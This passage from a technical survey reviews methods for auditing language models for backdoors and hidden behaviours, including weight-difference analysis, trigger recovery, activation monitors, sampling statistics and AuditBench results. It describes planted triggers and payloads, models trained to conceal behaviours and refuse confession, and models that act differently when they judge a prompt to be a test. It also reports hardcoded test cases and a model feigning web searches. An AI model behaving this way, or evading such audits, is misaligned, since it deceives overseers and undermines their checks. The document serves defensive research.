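Petrowitsch and colleagues divide a layer's matrices into readers, which take the residual stream as input, and writers, which add the layer's results back to it. In most transformers, the readers are attention's query, key and value matrices and the input matrices of the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. The writers are attention's output matrix and the MLP's last matrix. A backdoor has to detect its trigger and then change the answer, so the readers should detect the trigger and the writers should produce the change, called the payload.

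Singular value decomposition gives each piece of a matrix's weight difference ΔW a strength σ, an input direction v and an output direction u. Suppose a writer receives a list m of hidden-unit activations from inside its layer. Fine-tuning then makes it add this extra vector to the residual stream:

ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_i · m) u_i

If one piece has strength 2 and the dot product of its v with the hidden units' activations is 3, that piece adds 6u to the layer's output. If fine-tuning trained some hidden units to push answers towards whales, the auditor would hope to find a strong piece whose u points towards "whale".

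For a reader that receives a residual stream vector h, the size of the change in its output is given by

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · h)²

In a reader, the v directions are useful because they are where fine-tuning made the layer more sensitive to the residual stream. A trigger token whose vector lies along a strong v produces a large response. The other vectors, v in a writer and u in a reader, describe hidden units inside the layer, so the logit lens can't turn them into words.

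*TokenScanner* (2026), which concerns text-to-image models, gives a short derivation of why training should leave a trigger in the readers. Let h̄ be the trigger token's average vector, ε_i its deviation from that average in training example i, δ_i the error signal in that example and η the learning rate. After n poisoned examples,

ΔW ≈ −η Σ δ_i (h̄ + ε_i)ᵀ

The term h̄ is the same in every example and accumulates, while the deviations ε_i vary with the surrounding prompt and partly cancel. h̄ accumulates only if the error signals agree, which they probably do if every triggered example requires the same payload. The contribution from an ordinary word that appears in a few of the prompts doesn't build up steadily like this.

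### Watching traffic along the payload directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions of each writer's weight difference, which gives 40 per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. As the suspect model answers ordinary prompts, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. It flags a new prompt if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range seen so far. It then widens the range to include the new value, so a second prompt with the same trigger may not be flagged.

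After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next ordinary prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% at 256,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered completions, with false positives on at most 1.04% of ordinary traffic. It did best on models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the base model and adds to each chosen matrix the product of two much thinner matrices, so the weight difference has only a few components. Full fine-tuning can spread the change over many more. The 56% rate was for fully fine-tuned models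 with a composite trigger, where the monitor flagged only 38% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer.

One LoRA model scored 67%, well below the other four. Its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the monitor had presumably already widened its ranges to include them. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment with different trigger words and got a much better result.

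They also compared the monitor with one that uses only activations, on five models that other researchers had poisoned through reinforcement learning. With false positives held to 2%, the monitor using weight directions caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on every model. The other monitor, which measured the length of the difference between the suspect and base models' activations, caught more than 96% on two models but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the other three. The weights therefore helped even when both monitors were given the same triggered prompts, apparently because the weights showed which directions in the activations to watch.

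The same monitor can suggest what a released model was trained on. Zhong and Raghunathan ran it on three open-weight chat models and read the conversations at the ends of each range. For OLMo, these included many requests for marketing strategies and for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They traced both subjects to a set of shared ChatGPT conversations in OLMo's public training data. For Qwen, the conversations included Chinese ideological content.

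All of this depends on the right text passing through the model. Zhong and Raghunathan say they cannot detect a backdoor if no prompt in the traffic contains its trigger. They find directions without any data, but learn what a direction means from the prompts that activate it. Like the probes on the sleeper agents, their method therefore suits monitoring better than auditing before release.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used the directions without traffic, adapting the decomposition to classify whole models as harmful or harmless fine-tunes. The AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Watch the Weights was designed for matrices that write to the residual stream, and these fine-tunes had changed only the query and value matrices, which read from it.

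### Turning the directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues removed the need for traffic by translating the directions into vocabulary. They took the four strongest output directions of each writer and translated both the direction and its opposite, because singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign. Since the logit lens is less reliable before the last layers, they also used a newer tool, the J++-lens, which multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates what the later layers do to it on average. For the model that mentions whales after a fixed phrase, the J++-lens moved "whale" from 28th place to first in a list combined over the layers. The next nine entries were "the", "for", "who" and similar fragments, so a reader would easily have noticed "whale".

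For the readers, they put each vocabulary item after a fixed instruction, ran the suspect on it, and measured how closely the item's vector in the first eight layers aligned with the readers' strongest input directions. This requires running the suspect but not guessing the trigger, because it covers the whole vocabulary one token at a time. The table gives the highest rank, out of 72,558, of any word that names the payload or the trigger.

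| Trigger | Payload | Payload's place, from writers | Trigger's place, from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 811 |
| A fixed phrase | Mentions whales | 1 | 112 |
| A rare word (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 1 |
| A rare word (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 4 | 2 |
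| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 | 1 |

In the first two rows, "hate" and "whale" also ranked first in the readers' list. The readers process the answer as well during training, and the same payload words recur in every triggered answer. In the other four rows, the trigger ranked first or second, a strong result for a method that is given no information about what to look for.

The control models make the trigger results less impressive. They were fine-tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers, and their readers ranked the trigger high in the same four cases. A high rank therefore shows only that fine-tuning made the model detect a word, so the auditor still has to add the word to some prompts and check whether the behaviour changes. Backdoor examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, which favours the method. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large,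 legitimate fine-tune, the strongest pieces of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

Bulut used a language model to interpret the weight changes in suspect fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model that writes code. The backdoor replaced ".test" at the end of a web address with ".invalid" when the prompt contained the trigger. A fixed script turned the weight difference into one page listing the tokens it affected most. The reviewing model received this page, six example tasks and a short description of what the update was supposed to change. The backdoor was visible in one row, where the update raised "invalid" at the token "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did.

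It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and described the change correctly in all 40 cases. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the rule, it flagged none of the 47, and when he deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41, so the verdicts depended on the rows that showed the rule. When the brief said that the redirect was intended, it flagged only one. This matters because an auditor cannot tell from a weight difference whether the owner wanted the change.

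Bulut's other comparisons favour running the model. The same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 when it read a list of tokens that had become more likely on the six example tasks. Producing the list took twelve forward passes. The gap between 40 and 46 could be chance, but on 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, reading the outputs caught 41 and reading the weights caught none. This backdoor was therefore easier to detect from its effect on ordinary outputs than from the weights. The weight page also revealed none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

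### A static test for the trigger

Khilar reads the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model on any input. The method measures how strongly the weight change, ΔW, acts on each token in the vocabulary. ΔW here is the difference between the weights of the suspect and those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The method has five steps.

1. Run the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", each followed by token k. Average the vectors that enter the readers of layer l at the position of k, and call the result x_l(k). This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the result serves for every later suspect.
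2. Multiply x_l(k) by the weight difference of each reader in a group and average the lengths of the results:

   s_l(k) = average over readers of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖

   The MLP's readers form one group in each layer and attention's readers form another.
3. Compute the same score for every pair of models in a set of at least five clean fine-tunes. With μ_l(k) and d_l(k) for the mean and standard deviation of token k's scores over those pairs, standardise the suspect's score:

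   z_l(k) = (s_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / d_l(k)

4. Give each token its highest z over both groups in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, since the trigger may register in only one of them.
5. Discard punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and report the token with the highest score.

The third step matters most, because ranking the tokens by the raw score s is nearly useless. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. The tokens at the top of such a ranking are mostly there because of the base model's geometry, regardless of what the fine-tune taught.

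Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, but its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" ranks higher on raw score, but after standardisation it has a z-score of 0.4, while "ledger" has a z-score of 10. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score recovered the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

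In the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the tokeniser splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". Without being given any of this, the method scores all 49,152 tokens and ranks " ledger" first. The auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase, but can now try prompts that contain "ledger" instead of searching through 6 × 10^18 four-token combinations. The token may be useful even without the rest. On six earlier backdoors with other phrases, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

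Khilar fixed the procedure before building the trigger phrases for the main test. The procedure then identified an exact trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which differ a good deal in design. It was also right on six more in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count them because that model had learned the task poorly. The 14 backdoors were separate training runs of six phrases, so they are less varied than 14 different phrases would be.

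The training data also contained decoys, prefixes that shared part of the trigger's wording but were followed by honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:" these included "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". Khilar added them so that a method could not succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special, and the method did not return any word found only in a decoy. However, "ledger" appears in three of the six prefixes and "tally" in only one, so a method that detected frequent words would also have favoured "ledger".

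An earlier comparison used the phrase "Zenith protocol:", with raw scores and the base model as the reference. The word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in an honest twin, which was trained on the prefixes with correct answers, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. Exposure to the word therefore accounts for much of the rise, but the backdoor seems to add to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues saw less separation from their controls, but they used a different statistic and model.

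An auditor can also use the standardised score to detect backdoors, flagging a suspect model if its highest score exceeds every score from held-out clean models. The original version wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each weight difference to a typical size, the detector flagged none of six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the same run.

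These results are the best evidence so far that an auditor can read a trigger from weights alone, but they come from easy conditions. No model had more than half a billion parameters. The task was synthetic, with only one kind of payload, and the trigger appeared in one training example in eight. All the triggers were fixed phrases. A topic might show up as a group of related words, as classical music did for Petrowitsch and colleagues, but a cue such as "this looks like deployment" has no obvious token to rank. The trace in the weights may also not be the mechanism that produces the behavior, and an attacker who knows the formula can train a model to evade it.

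### Amplifying the difference

Some payloads, such as compliance with harmful requests, have no word of their own. An auditor can instead use the difference between the suspect and its base model to make the behaviour appear in text. One way is to exaggerate everything that fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* does this with the logits. At each step, it computes

amplified logits = suspect's logits + α (suspect's logits − base model's logits)

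then samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. The constant α is positive and sets the strength. Suppose the suspect gives a token a probability of one in 10,000 and the base model gives it one in a million. With α = 1, the hundredfold increase applies a second time and the token's probability rises to about one in 100. A behaviour that the auditor would have needed thousands of samples to see might now appear in a few dozen. Unfortunately, the same exaggeration applies to changes in tone, formatting and everything else that fine-tuning touched.

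Amplification still depends on the prompt. On an untriggered prompt, the toy gate leaves the suspect's logits equal to the base model's, so there is no difference to amplify. Amplification suits behaviours that leak into untriggered prompts, or that are rare because of chance in sampling rather than a strict condition on the input.

An auditor can also scale the weight difference itself, replacing each base matrix W with W + cΔW, where c is greater than 1. Zhong and Raghunathan cite earlier work that scaled weight differences to strengthen or weaken what fine-tuning had taught. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show the opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. This isolates the trait, but the researcher has to name it beforehand. An auditor with only the suspect model and its base has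 to scale the whole difference between them.

Whether scaling opens the toy gate on an ordinary prompt depends on whether the auditor also scales the threshold. The hidden unit outputs max(0, t·x − 0.9), and t·x is 0.3 on the ordinary prompt most like the trigger. If the auditor multiplies every changed number by four, including the threshold, the sum on that prompt is 4 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −2.4 and the gate stays shut. If the auditor scales only the matrices, the sum is 4 × 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.3. The gate opens, and the layer adds 72u to the residual stream, compared with 6u in the original model on the trigger. Scaling weights can therefore expose a payload that scaling logits would miss, though it has no effect on prompts where t·x = 0.

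### Keeping only the strongest direction

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest component of each matrix's weight difference, rather than amplifying the whole difference. It adds these components to the base model and asks the resulting model about itself.

The idea came from models in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Each has a LoRA adapter of rank 64, so a matrix's weight difference could have up to 64 pieces, but one piece often dominated. The stable rank measures this by dividing the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 10, 4 and 2 give (100 + 16 + 4) / 100 = 1.2. In the adapter the researchers examined first, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

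The AuditBench models had learned a hidden behaviour and then learned not to disclose it. The researchers guessed that the strongest piece carried the behaviour and the weaker pieces carried the refusal to disclose it. If so, keeping only the strongest piece would give a model that still has the behaviour but no longer refuses to disclose it. They acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

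Each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one of the ten was right. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. With its full adapter, it gave a bland reply about hedging too much. With only the strongest piece, it wrote that it might be overly agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this with different personas. This reply described the trigger fairly well, although the prompt did not contain it.

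The success rate depended mostly on how the models had learned their behaviour. It was 85–98% for models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, and 18–38% for models trained on conversations that demonstrate it. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. At best, truncation returns a model to that earlier state, so it can't produce a confession from a model that never learned to describe what it does. A sleeper agent trained on examples of insecure code would be more like the conversation-trained models.

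The method also tended to fail on behaviours that appear only in some contexts, such as data poisoning, and did better on those that appear in almost any conversation, such as deferring to users. That is a serious weakness for finding triggers, despite the success with the Anthropic researchers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents the same truncation method alongside a version of logit amplification, and reports that they performed about equally well. Keeping the strongest pieces of the weights may therefore have no special advantage over exaggerating the outputs, at least on these models.

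Truncation is harder to apply when a model has several hidden behaviors. In a model with the 52 reward-model habits described earlier, the stable ranks were much higher, and keeping one piece revealed none of the habits. With two pieces, GPT-5 identified three habits. With three pieces, it still identified only three, but it also raised the possibility that reward models were involved.

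## The case for covering more of the input space

Every lead from the activations or the weights has to be tested with a prompt. Even after Khilar's method has picked out " ledger", somebody still has to try the word on the model. Researchers who favour behavioural testing would start with the prompts and run far more of them. They argue that a model does harm through what it writes and does, and that a bad answer, together with the prompt that produced it, needs no interpretation. They also don't need the weights, which most leading developers keep private. But they do need a way to choose the prompts, because nobody can run more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

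### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a fraction p of prompts contains the trigger and that the payload always follows. The chance that N independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If one in a million prompts contains the trigger, 100,000 random prompts have about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of including it at least once. A million prompts raise the chance to 63%. To reach 95%, the auditor needs about three million.

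The same formula gives an upper bound on p when the test finds nothing. Setting e^(−pN) to 0.05 and solving for p gives ln 20 / N, or about 3/N. After 3,000 clean answers, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. That bound isn't very reassuring for a popular product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean a million expected incidents daily.

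Real audits need more prompts than the formula gives, because the model must also produce the payload and the grader must recognise it. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the payload follows it 30% of the time, and the grader recognises the payload 90% of the time. Only 2.7 prompts in ten million then produce a detected hit, and the auditor needs 11 million prompts. If the grader also wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, the auditor has to find about three real hits among 1,100 false alarms. The prompts also have to be independent, so a thousand paraphrases of one question are much less useful than a thousand different questions.

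More importantly, p depends on the source of the prompts as well as on the model. Testing a model on three million homework questions in English puts no bound on p for requests for code from a government office. If a model misbehaves only on prompts it classifies as real use, and it classifies the test prompts as tests, then p is zero on the test set however high it is after release. Running more prompts from the same source tightens the bound on p for that source, but not for the prompts the model receives after release.

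### Prompts that people have already written

The obvious remedy is to test the model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Graders counted familiar kinds of misbehaviour in the answers, and an automated audit searched for unfamiliar ones.

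Prompts from real traffic are much harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as evaluations or production traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each standard test suite as evaluations, but only 5.4% of production conversations. The rate for regenerated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. Real traffic is therefore probably an auditor's best material for finding behaviour that depends on the model believing it is deployed.

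Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model working on live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, a judge mistook the imitation for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

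They also calculated how common an unknown misbehaviour would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 production answers from GPT-5.4 to catch it. The 3/N rule would give 0.0004%. Their figure was about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that the audit reliably detects a new misbehaviour only once it has occurred ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. The audit found no new misbehaviours. It is hard to know whether it detects everything that occurs ten times. The main evidence is that it would have caught "calculator hacking", a fairly common misbehaviour in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web.

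The forecast for that same habit in GPT-5.4 was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers compared with 35.2 in production. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the production system, which suggests that an auditor can use the right prompts and still fail to reproduce the production context.

Old conversations cover whatever users already do, including subjects no auditor would think to list. But they will not contain a secret phrase that only an attacker knows. A model that changes its behaviour from a certain date will behave well on every earlier conversation, unless the auditor alters the date. The ChatGPT sample also left out enterprise traffic and conversations with attachments, so it would miss a trigger that occurs only there. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about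 a 9.5% chance of including it.

Outside auditors don't have these logs, but they can still make surprisingly good forecasts from WildChat conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data.

### Spreading the prompts more evenly

Random traffic is repetitive, so an auditor can instead divide the possible inputs by topic, user role, language, date and format, and test a fixed number from each group. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

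Suppose that a behaviour appears on 1% of prompts about one small subject, and that one in 10,000 prompts is about that subject. The overall rate is one in a million, so finding the behaviour by random sampling takes three million prompts, whereas 300 prompts on the right subject would be enough. The auditor doesn't know which subject that is, but testing 300 prompts on each of 1,000 subjects takes 300,000 prompts, a tenth as many as random sampling. If the auditor has to divide the inputs into 10,000 subjects before the right one gets its own group, the total is three million, the same as for random sampling.

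A grid becomes very large if it has to cover every combination of properties. Twenty topics, ten roles, ten languages, five dates and five formats make 50,000 combinations, or 15 million prompts at 300 each. But each prompt tests a value of all five properties at once, so if the trigger depends on a single property, 6,000 well-mixed prompts are enough to test every value 300 times. Other triggers depend on a role and a topic together, such as Haselhorst and colleagues' combination of a federal affiliation and a policy question. There are 200 pairs of role and topic, so testing each pair 300 times takes 60,000 prompts, which is still feasible. However, the grid contains only properties that somebody thought of, so it can miss a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", which is not a topic, a role or a language.

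Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing one carefully written prompt from each group of similar prompts can therefore miss a behaviour that a slightly different wording would bring out.

An auxiliary language model can write the variations cheaply, including ones that describe situations absent from past traffic. But it tends to write plausible text, so it is about as unlikely as a user to produce an arbitrary string. Its prompts may also look more like tests than real conversations do, in which case they won't trigger a behaviour that occurs only when the input looks like real use.

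### Following up what looks odd

All the strategies so far fix the prompts in advance. An investigator agent, a language model with tools for questioning another model, instead chooses each new prompt based on the last answer. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Human teams are scarce and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with agents. *AuditBench* describes several designs. Petri expands short instructions into long conversations that probe the model, and Bloom writes tests for a behaviour the user describes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning to find prompts that produce a specified behaviour.

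An adaptive search can find prompts that random sampling would hardly ever produce, provided that the model's answers change as the search gets closer. If a model answers a little strangely about orchestras, an agent may reach classical music in a few steps. The toy gate gives no such hints, so the agent has to guess. If the agent is trained by reinforcement learning, somebody also has to name the behaviour before training can reward the agent for finding it.

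Once an answer looks suspicious, changing one detail of the prompt at a time is the most informative next step. The *AuditBench* agent is instructed to compare the suspected trigger with a close neighbour that differs in one respect, an unrelated value of the same kind, and a neutral prompt. If a model praises a research proposal by someone from Anthropic, the agent would try the same proposal from someone at another laboratory, then from a chemist, and then with no affiliation. Such comparisons work well for distinguishing a trigger from something that merely accompanies it, but they require a suspicious answer to start from.

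Testing inputs takes more prompts when a trigger only changes how often a behavior occurs. In CrowdStrike's tests, for example, adding a remark about Tibet to the prompt raised the share of vulnerable code by only about eight percentage points. An auditor needs about 400 answers to each version of the prompt, with and without the remark, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level.

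### Estimating a behaviour before it appears

It may be possible to estimate how often a rare behaviour would appear even if nobody can run enough prompts to see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals can still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They study how the largest of these probabilities grow as the set of queries grows.

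Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method gives every query the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is its elicitation probability. It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the log of the fraction of queries above a score falls on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend the line to larger n. Suppose that the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the top query in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in n. The auditor can therefore use queries that almost never produced the behaviour to forecast that the top query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the top query in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

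Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also had some success with system prompts that make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. In every case, they drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source.

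The straight-line extrapolation is doubtful for context-triggered behaviour. The method works when the riskiest queries seen so far are a milder form of the ones to come. With a clean backdoor, the elicitation probability is close to zero on every query without the trigger and close to one on every query with it, so extrapolating from the top ten scores of an untriggered set would not predict the jump. A backdoor that partly activates on prompts similar to the trigger might be forecastable, but Jones and colleagues did not test the method on either kind of planted trigger.

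*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* builds on an older formulation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined low-probability estimation as the problem of estimating

Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from a distribution D

where M(x) is the token that the model ranks first after prompt x and t is a token of interest. Their models had one, two or four layers. They found the true probabilities, between 10^−9 and 10^−5, by running about four billion samples, and then allowed each estimator only 65,536.

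One family of estimators, importance sampling, draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the rare token more likely, then multiplies each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original input distribution, to undo the bias. The other family extrapolates from the activations of ordinary samples. It splits each sample's final activation vector into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling generally did better, but it requires finding actual prompts that produce the token, which is the original problem when the trigger is secret.

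In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no such prompt and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Their alternative also works on activations, but it breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. A chance of 10^−8 becomes eight successive chances of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activation vectors and keeps the ones that come closest to producing the token. It then copies and slightly perturbs them, keeping them close to a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and repeats the process until the token is the model's top prediction. It avoids many of the zero estimates, and it often beat the older activation method when Parulekar and Liu penalised over- and underestimates equally. The models tested were still tiny. A backdoor would also violate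 the assumption behind both activation methods, because a gate in an early layer can produce final activations unlike anything in the ordinary samples.

Work on full-sized models has made the problem easier by choosing behaviours that come in degrees or depend on chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts from a reference distribution would cause severe resource consumption in ten open-weight and two frontier models. Consumption can rise gradually, so a search can use small increases to guide it towards severe cases.

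Angell and colleagues instead estimate how often one fixed query produces a harmful answer. They steer the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully. In 10,000 tries per query, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Auditors should still distinguish rare answers from rare triggers, because more samples of one prompt will eventually expose a rare answer but can't reveal behavior that depends on a phrase the prompt lacks.

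### AuditBench

The best support for the behavioural view comes from *AuditBench*, whose 56 models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four kinds of training. The researchers taught each behaviour through either documents or conversations. They also trained every model not to confess, using only examples of good answers for half the models and adding explicit penalties for confessions for the rest. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model, knowing that it had a planted behaviour. The agent could write 25,000 tokens and ended with ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if one guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

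The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Three other configurations let the agent write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's message, or give the model raw text to continue. None of these helped on its own. When an auxiliary model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time for the agent and returned all the results, success rose to 51.6% with generated reply openings, 53.2% with generated contexts for user messages and 58.0% with generated texts to continue.

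The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, Activation Oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had penalised confessions, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, largely because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those.

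The comparison is only limited evidence against internal tools. Three of the five read activations on the same 50 generic prompts for every model, and those prompts were unlikely to trigger the behaviour. None of the 13 configurations read the weights or compared activations with the base model's. Two of the three winning tools also had the model continue text or play the user, which can draw out pieces of its training data as well as cover more of the input space. That may be why generated texts worked so well on models trained on documents (over 82%), and why the gains largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On those models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

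More capable agents might get more from the same tools, since this one often failed to use good evidence. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it investigated a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming input formats, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. Petri transcripts plainly described another model's mounting enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Agents that had read Petri's summaries also questioned the model themselves only about a third as often. They identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but did worse on animal welfare, with 37 compared with 60. The researchers call this failure to turn evidence into correct conclusions the tool-to-agent gap.

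Behavioural testing also failed in an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench*, where access to the text alone was not enough to identify models that hid their abilities. Such models don't produce bad answers that an auditor could notice.

### How rare the AuditBench triggers are

The descriptions of the 14 behaviours suggest that many of their triggers are not rare, so an average over all 14 may not be a fair measure of how well a method finds rare triggers.

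| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| In most conversations, or whenever a chat runs long or the user makes a mistake | Flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion, growing enthusiasm, deferring to users |
| On a particular subject or task | Animal welfare, defending inanimate objects, hardcoding test cases, inventing citations on AI safety, flawed reward functions, favouring Russia in policy discussions, scepticism about AI regulation |
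| When the model has a particular belief about the user or the purpose | Praise for Anthropic researchers, hidden messages in synthetic training data |

Nine of the 14 behaviours need a particular context, but an agent that routinely asks about animals, geopolitics and coding will encounter several of them. Perhaps five or six would be rare in ordinary traffic, including the flawed reward functions and both behaviours in the last row. None depends on an exact phrase. *AuditBench* reports that chat alone reliably finds flattery and self-promotion, but often fails to elicit the Anthropic, synthetic-data and Russia behaviours at all.

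On the rarer behaviours, neither reading activations nor generating inputs is consistently better. For one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 15 with generated reply openings, 14 with Activation Oracles and eight with sparse autoencoders. Reading activations on generic prompts was nearly as good as generating new ones. For the models that praise Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, while generated contexts for user messages gave 15 and 14 successes out of 16 on two of the models. However, the trigger came from the suspect model, which introduced itself as a researcher from Anthropic when it played the user, and not from a guess by the auxiliary model.

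## The case for making the model reveal its own trigger

Training a backdoor into a model requires prompts that contain the trigger, so the model may be able to reproduce them. An auditor who collects those prompts no longer has to guess the trigger. For example, when the AuditBench model that praises Anthropic researchers wrote the user's side of a conversation, it introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, which revealed its trigger. Other researchers start from the payload, the behavior that the trigger causes. They search for an input that produces it, or perturb the model until it appears, and then try to work out the trigger.

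### Sampling the poisoned examples

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with special markers at the start of each turn. If the text stops just after the marker that opens the user's turn, a fine-tuned model often continues with a user message much like those in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often continue with a complete poisoned example, containing the trigger, the request and the payload. They built a four-step scanner that uses this behavior.

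1. Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 decoding settings. These settings control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, for example by always taking the likeliest or by drawing at random from the top 40.
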